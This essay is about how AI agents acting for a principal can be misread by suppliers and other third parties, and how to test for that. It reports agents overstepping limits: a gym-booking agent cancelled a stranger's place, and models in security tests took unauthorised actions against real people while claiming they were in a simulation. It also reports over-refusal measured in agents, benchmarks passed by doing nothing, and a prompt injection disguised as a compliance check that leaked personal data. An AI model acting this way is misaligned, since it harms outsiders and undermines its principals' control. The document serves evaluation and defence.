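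These players at least see each other's moves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that when a state doesn't know its rival has misread it, one misperception can start a long spiral of conflict. Similarly, a manager who has never seen the agent's email wouldn't know why the supplier had become difficult, and might well retaliate.

### How people handle errors in experiments

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people at Harvard play this game for money. After each round, a pair continued with probability 7/8, so games lasted about eight rounds. In the main versions, the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Players learned when it had reversed their own move, but they saw only their partner's actual move, not the intended one.

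A player who cooperated gave up some points, and the partner received between 1.5 and 4 times as many. People cooperated 32% of the time at the lowest return, where the theory predicts no cooperation, and 49% to 61% of the time at the three higher returns. Fudenberg and colleagues also tried lower error rates at the highest return.

| Error rate | Overall cooperation | Kept cooperating after a partner's first defection | Resumed cooperating after retaliating |
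|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

People were much more patient when they knew that mistakes happened. Many said afterwards that they had assumed a partner's first defection was a mistake. At the three higher returns, when one move in eight went wrong, only 6% to 9% of players seem to have used tit-for-tat. Most of the common cooperative strategies called for retaliation only after two or three defections.

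In simulations of the highest-return version, retaliating only after two defections in a row did better than any other strategy people used, while always defecting earned 29% less. FORRT's catalogue of repeated studies records one successful replication of *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*.

Unlike a supplier dealing with AI agents, these players knew the exact error rate. But the results still give the supplier a reason to overlook a first mistake by a customer worth keeping.

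### When others abuse the excuse

A supplier who forgives mistakes invites customers to pass off deliberate acts as mistakes. Some of the Harvard players reported cooperating at first and then defecting, hoping their partners would blame the computer.

In the simulations, the most profitable way to exploit patient partners was to defect at the start and cooperate later. It beat the best cooperative strategy by only 0.2% at the highest return, but by about 5% at a lower one, and hardly anyone used it. Customers might learn to exploit patience more often in a trade where they can cancel freely by blaming their software.

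Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, tested the excuse directly. Their 312 participants, in Nottingham, played a similar game with an error rate of one in eight moves. In half the sessions, players had to send a message saying which move they had chosen. A player could therefore defect and claim to have chosen cooperation, the equivalent of saying "the AI did it".

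Most of these claims were false. When a player defected and claimed to have meant to cooperate, the defection was a real accident in only 24% of cases in the version with higher returns and 8% in the version with lower returns. The excuse still worked to some extent, as the table shows.

| What the partner had just done | Forgiven, higher returns | Forgiven, lower returns |
|---|---|---|
| Defected with the excuse, after cooperating in the round before | 52% | 31% |
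| Defected and admitted it, after cooperating in the round before | 29% | 14% |
| Defected with the excuse twice in a row | 16% | 7% |

Messages raised overall cooperation from 33% to 44% when returns were high but did not improve it when returns were low. An explanation therefore seems to help mainly when both sides already have a reason to keep dealing with each other, as do a supplier and a firm that buys from him every August. Even that supplier is unlikely to accept the same excuse twice, so a manager whose agent really has made two mistakes will look much like one who is lying.

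People do much better when they can see what a partner intended. In an earlier version of the experiment, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, let players see each other's intended moves as well as their actual moves. These players cooperated about as much as people in games without errors, and most judged their partners only by their intentions. This is a good argument for agent logs that outsiders can check, although a log shows only what the manager told her agent, not everything she wanted.

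The supplier can protect himself without working out who is honest. He could accept the first explanation if the manager covers his loss, ask for a purchase order the next time, and require a deposit if it happens again. A customer with a faulty agent can accept these terms, which leave very little to gain from inventing excuses.

### The gym place that the agent couldn't restore

Some mistakes can't be undone by the time the principal hears about them. Andrew, the Australian whose agent cancelled a stranger's place on a gym waiting list, told the agent to put the stranger back. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that it couldn't because the booking software stopped users from making a booking or joining a list on someone else's behalf, but not from cancelling for them. The agent told Andrew that the stranger would have to rejoin at the back.

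Reports in August 2026 disagreed about the order of events. According to The Next Web, the agent had already cancelled the stranger's place when Andrew asked whether it could move him up. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, says the agent removed the stranger to achieve what Andrew had requested, but without his explicit approval. If he asked before the agent cancelled the place, his disavowal is less convincing. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that the request itself risked causing trouble because the gym offered no legitimate way to jump the queue. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) is more sympathetic, and doubts that people should have to add "without hacking anything" when they ask for a gym class.

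Andrew took some of the right steps. He tried to reverse the act and had the agent report the flaw to the company that made the booking software. But nobody appears to have told the stranger. The agent had the stranger's user ID, so Andrew could have sent it to the gym and asked the staff to restore the stranger's place by hand. He could also have given up the place he had gained. Neither would have helped after the class was over.

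Before an agent changes anything that belongs to someone else, it should check that it can reverse the change. If it can't, it should ask its user first. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends human approval especially where an agent's actions may involve other users. Andrew's agent called its cancellation a test, but it could have tested the system on Andrew's own booking.

The manager's unwanted order also harmed a buyer she had never heard of, whom the supplier turned away. He has no contract with either of them, and her £1,400 goes to the supplier. He would have got his chairs if she had phoned within the hour.

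## Testing how an agent represents its principal

The manager would rather learn that her agent's holds look like orders before a supplier turns a buyer away. She can find out by showing its messages to readers who know no more than a supplier would:

1. Write scenarios in which the useful next step could look like a commitment, a threat or a claim. Record what the principal wants in each one and what the agent may do.
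2. Let the agent act.
3. Show the result to readers who see only what the third party would see, and ask what they think the principal intends.
4. Compare their answers with the principal's real instructions.

| Situation | Useful next step | What a reader might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier asks how many chairs the office needs | Tell him 200 | She has ordered them |
| A delivery is late for the third time | Ask for a new date | She will close the account if he misses it |
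| A quote form asks what kind of organisation is buying | Fill in the form | The firm is a charity |

Her table of permissions determines which steps the agent may take alone. The test should include some steps the agent ought to ask about and some so harmless that it should take them without asking.

Test messages should not be able to reach a real supplier, who might respond by pulling stock from sale. Telling the agent that everything is simulated isn't enough to prevent this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

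### What to ask the readers

The best readers are people who do the third party's job. A furniture salesman, for example, knows what a quantity, a price and a date usually mean. The manager's colleagues are less suitable because they know too much about what she wants. Readers should see everything a supplier would observe, not just the email.

The reader should also see the same AI label as the supplier, or no label if the supplier would see none. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) found that when people thought an out-of-place remark came from an AI, they were less likely to treat it as deliberate and more likely to attribute it to a misunderstanding. A reader with the wrong label may therefore forgive a message that a supplier would act on.

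The first question should be open, such as "What does this firm want, and what would you do next?", because asking "Is this an order?" suggests to the respondent that it is one. He can then say whether the firm has promised anything, what he thinks will happen if he refuses, and what the firm has told him about itself.

If several people read each message, the manager should count every reading instead of taking a majority vote. Suppose 30% of suppliers would mistake an email for an order. A majority of five readers would make that mistake only 16% of the time, so the email would usually pass.

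She should also mix in some enquiries that a person wrote. If readers also mistake 5% of those for orders, the agent's wording isn't the only cause of the misreadings.

### Two ways to fail

The unintended signal rate is the share of readings in which somebody sees a commitment, threat or claim that the principal didn't authorise. The needless restraint rate is the share of steps that the agent was free to take but refused, put off or referred back to the principal.

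In a hypothetical test of 300 scenarios, the agent may act alone in 200 and should ask first in 100. One person reads each message.

| | Cautious agent | Eager agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted steps taken, out of 200 | 120 | 196 |
| Needless restraint rate | 40% | 2% |
| Messages sent without asking when it should have asked | 0 | 24 |
| Unintended signals, out of all messages sent | 1 of 120 | 22 of 220 |
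| Unintended signal rate | 0.8% | 10% |

If the cautious agent asked her about all 80 steps it held back, the questions would cost £400 at £5 each. A single unwanted order costs £1,500, so the eager agent costs her more if even one of its 22 unintended signals leads to an order. But an agent that refused those 80 steps instead of asking about them would be of little use to her.

A test can reward an agent for doing nothing if it doesn't distinguish inaction from a correct refusal. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has agents serve simulated airline and shop customers, and scores them mainly on whether the company's database ends up correct. When the agent should refuse the customer, the correct database is the unchanged one. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous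 Agentic Benchmarks* (2025).

In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 models that dealt with outsiders for a simulated principal. They measured how often each model leaked a secret and how often it missed or refused a legitimate request. Nine models failed in less than 20% of runs, and three failed in more than half. Those three missed or refused legitimate requests in 67% of runs but leaked a secret in only 3%. For the nine better models, the figures were 14% and 12%. A test that counted only leaks would have ranked the three worst models first. Better instructions and extra training each reduced one kind of failure but increased the other.

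### How many runs are enough

Suppose readers find no unintended signals in 300 messages. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

An agent that fails 1% of the time therefore has about a one in 20 chance of passing the test without a mistake. Over 10,000 messages, it would send about 100 unintended signals.

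| Messages tested without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in 10,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

A single failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. Only messages the agent sent count towards the total, so if it sent 120 in 300 runs and readers found nothing wrong, the bound is about 2.5%.

The runs also have to be independent, so 60 messages with five readers each don't count as 300 runs. Liu tested negotiating agents on 1,435 scenarios, which were seven versions each of 205 situations, and treated each situation as one unit when estimating the uncertainty. If all seven versions of a situation always passed or failed together, a perfect score would put an upper bound of about 1.5% on the failure rate, compared with 0.2% for 1,435 independent scenarios.

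For the same reason, testing new scenarios is more informative than repeating old ones. In τ-bench, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of shop tasks on a single attempt. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved a task eight times in a row only 2% of the time. The actual figure was close to 25%, so it must have handled some tasks reliably and others badly. A tester who ran an easy scenario 300 times would learn very little about how the agent handles hard ones.

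If the agent fails and the manager rewrites its instructions, she needs fresh scenarios for the next test. Otherwise she may only have taught it to pass the old ones.

### Why the bound weakens in use

The 1% bound applies only to messages like those in the test. Suppose 5% of the agent's real messages concern broken chairs, which no scenario covered, and readers misread 20% of those. That adds 100 unintended signals per 10,000 messages. A model update or a lost instruction can also raise the rate.

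She should therefore repeat the test whenever the model, its tools or its instructions change. She could also send readers a random sample of real messages every month, with names removed. At 50 a month, she would need six months to collect 300, and the model, tools or instructions will probably have changed by then.

The bound is even weaker against a supplier who wants a commitment, because he doesn't choose his words at random. Suppose one message in 1,000 would trick the agent into confirming an order. A test with 300 random messages has a 74% chance of missing it, but a supplier who finds it can use it every time.

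Liu's negotiation experiments suggest which tricks to test. Hiding an instruction in the other side's message raised the share of negotiations with a breach by 16 percentage points, while false deadlines and invented rules made almost no difference. One agent handed over a customer's passport number and home address because someone sent it a message disguised as an automated compliance check. The manager should have someone play a supplier who tries such tricks, and report those results separately, because they show what a determined person can achieve rather than how often an ordinary supplier will misread an email.

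### What existing evaluations measure

Most tests of customer-service agents check whether they follow company policy. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass τ-bench while breaking the rules, for example by processing a return before the customer has confirmed it. *CXBench* (2026) addresses this by scoring the procedure separately from the outcome. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), the successor τ²-bench checks statements about the conversation as well as the database. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* judges the banking tasks in its latest version by the changes an agent makes in the company's records, not by "how polished or convincing the conversation sounds".

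These tests show whether a company's agent did its job, but the manager also needs to know what the person dealing with the agent thought it was doing. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) explains that the customers in the tests are usually language models too. The answer keys also need checking. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page describes a cleaned-up set of airline tasks, made because some of the original answers contradicted the policy, for instance by cancelling flights that the policy barred the agent from cancelling. Before scoring anything, the manager should have a colleague check her written instructions for similar contradictions.

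Other tests, including Liu's, check for unauthorised side effects, such as deals the principal never approved. Liu's test does not yet score false claims the agent makes to the other side. Its counterparties follow fixed rules, so they don't have to interpret the agent's words.

Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, test whether an agent stays faithful to the purpose its organisation gave it, a stricter standard than whether it has permission to use a tool. They built 887 examples for 35 agents and asked a monitor to separate legitimate requests from attacks, misuse and harmless requests outside the agent's job. Giving the monitor a written profile of the agent's purpose raised its score from 45% to 79%. The result supports giving the manager's table to any second model that checks her agent's drafts. But the profile represents the organisation's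 intentions, and the monitor checks the user's own request against it.

The closest existing measure of what a third party reads into an agent's actions is in *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses a "blind opponent", a language model that sees only the conversation and tries to work out the principal's secrets. It recovered 19% of the secrets, weighted by seriousness, from GPT-5.5's replies and 11% from Claude Opus 4.8's. Four people checked the inferences in a sample of cases and agreed almost completely with one another.

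This evaluation has the right structure, but it measures leaked secrets instead of unintended commitments, threats or claims. Li and Shi also come close, since they count remarks such as "She seems pretty motivated", which weaken a seller's position without stating a fact, but their judges are also language models. None of these evaluations measures what human recipients think the principal has promised, threatened or asserted.

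A model could still read many of the messages in the manager's test. Huang and colleagues found that combining four runs of the opponent, each with a different amount of randomness, recovered 26% to 39% more secrets than any single run. The manager could use several models as readers, preferably from companies other than the one that made her agent, and have people read a sample of the messages to check whether they agree with the models.

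### Watching the agent instead of questioning it

It would be easier to ask the agent whether a supplier would take its email as an order, but an agent that answers correctly may still send the email.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that during its security tests in July, AI models took unauthorised actions against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access and ran without its usual security safeguards.

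Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the situation in simulations. The model often went ahead even when it said, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. A security test is very different from an order for chairs, so the rates don't carry over, but an agent ordering chairs might show the same gap between what it says when asked and what it does.

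The model also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even then. If the manager's agent confirms an order and writes "this is probably a test" in its notes, she should still count the confirmation as a failure.

Afterwards, questioning the agent can help her choose a remedy. An agent that can't tell a hold from an order when asked may need clearer examples. If it can tell the difference but sends the order anyway, she needs software that blocks the email.

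### Records for a disputed message

When a supplier says that a manager ordered something, the manager has to trace the agent's message back to an instruction. Copty and colleagues' monitor reviews the request, the agent's tool calls in order, their outputs, the messages in between, any changes the agent made and its final answer. A dispute with an outsider, such as the supplier, requires a few more records.

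| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The exact message, with its recipient, time and any AI label | What the supplier saw |
| Earlier correspondence with him | How he was likely to read it |
| The instructions and permissions in force at that moment | Whether the agent had authority |
| The text the model was working from, including any summary of the earlier conversation | Whether it still had those instructions |
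| The model's version and settings | Whether an update changed its behaviour |
| Each tool call and its result | What else the agent did |
| Any approval, with a copy of what the approver saw | Whether she approved this wording |

Each outgoing message should have a reference number that also appears on all these records, which the agent must not be able to edit or delete. The manager should treat the agent's own explanation as one more record and not as the definitive account, since Järviniemi and colleagues found that models give invalid justifications for what they do.

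The records must also be complete. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for security tests that had gone wrong and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. In England, a supplier normally has six years to sue for breach of contract, so the manager should keep the records of any deal for at least that long. The records will contain other people's details, so few staff should have access to them.

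Suppose the disputed email says "We'll take 200 at £60", and the records show that her instructions banned orders but the summary the model was using when it wrote the email omitted the ban. She then has evidence to show the supplier, and good reason to enforce the ban in software and add a long correspondence like this one to the test.
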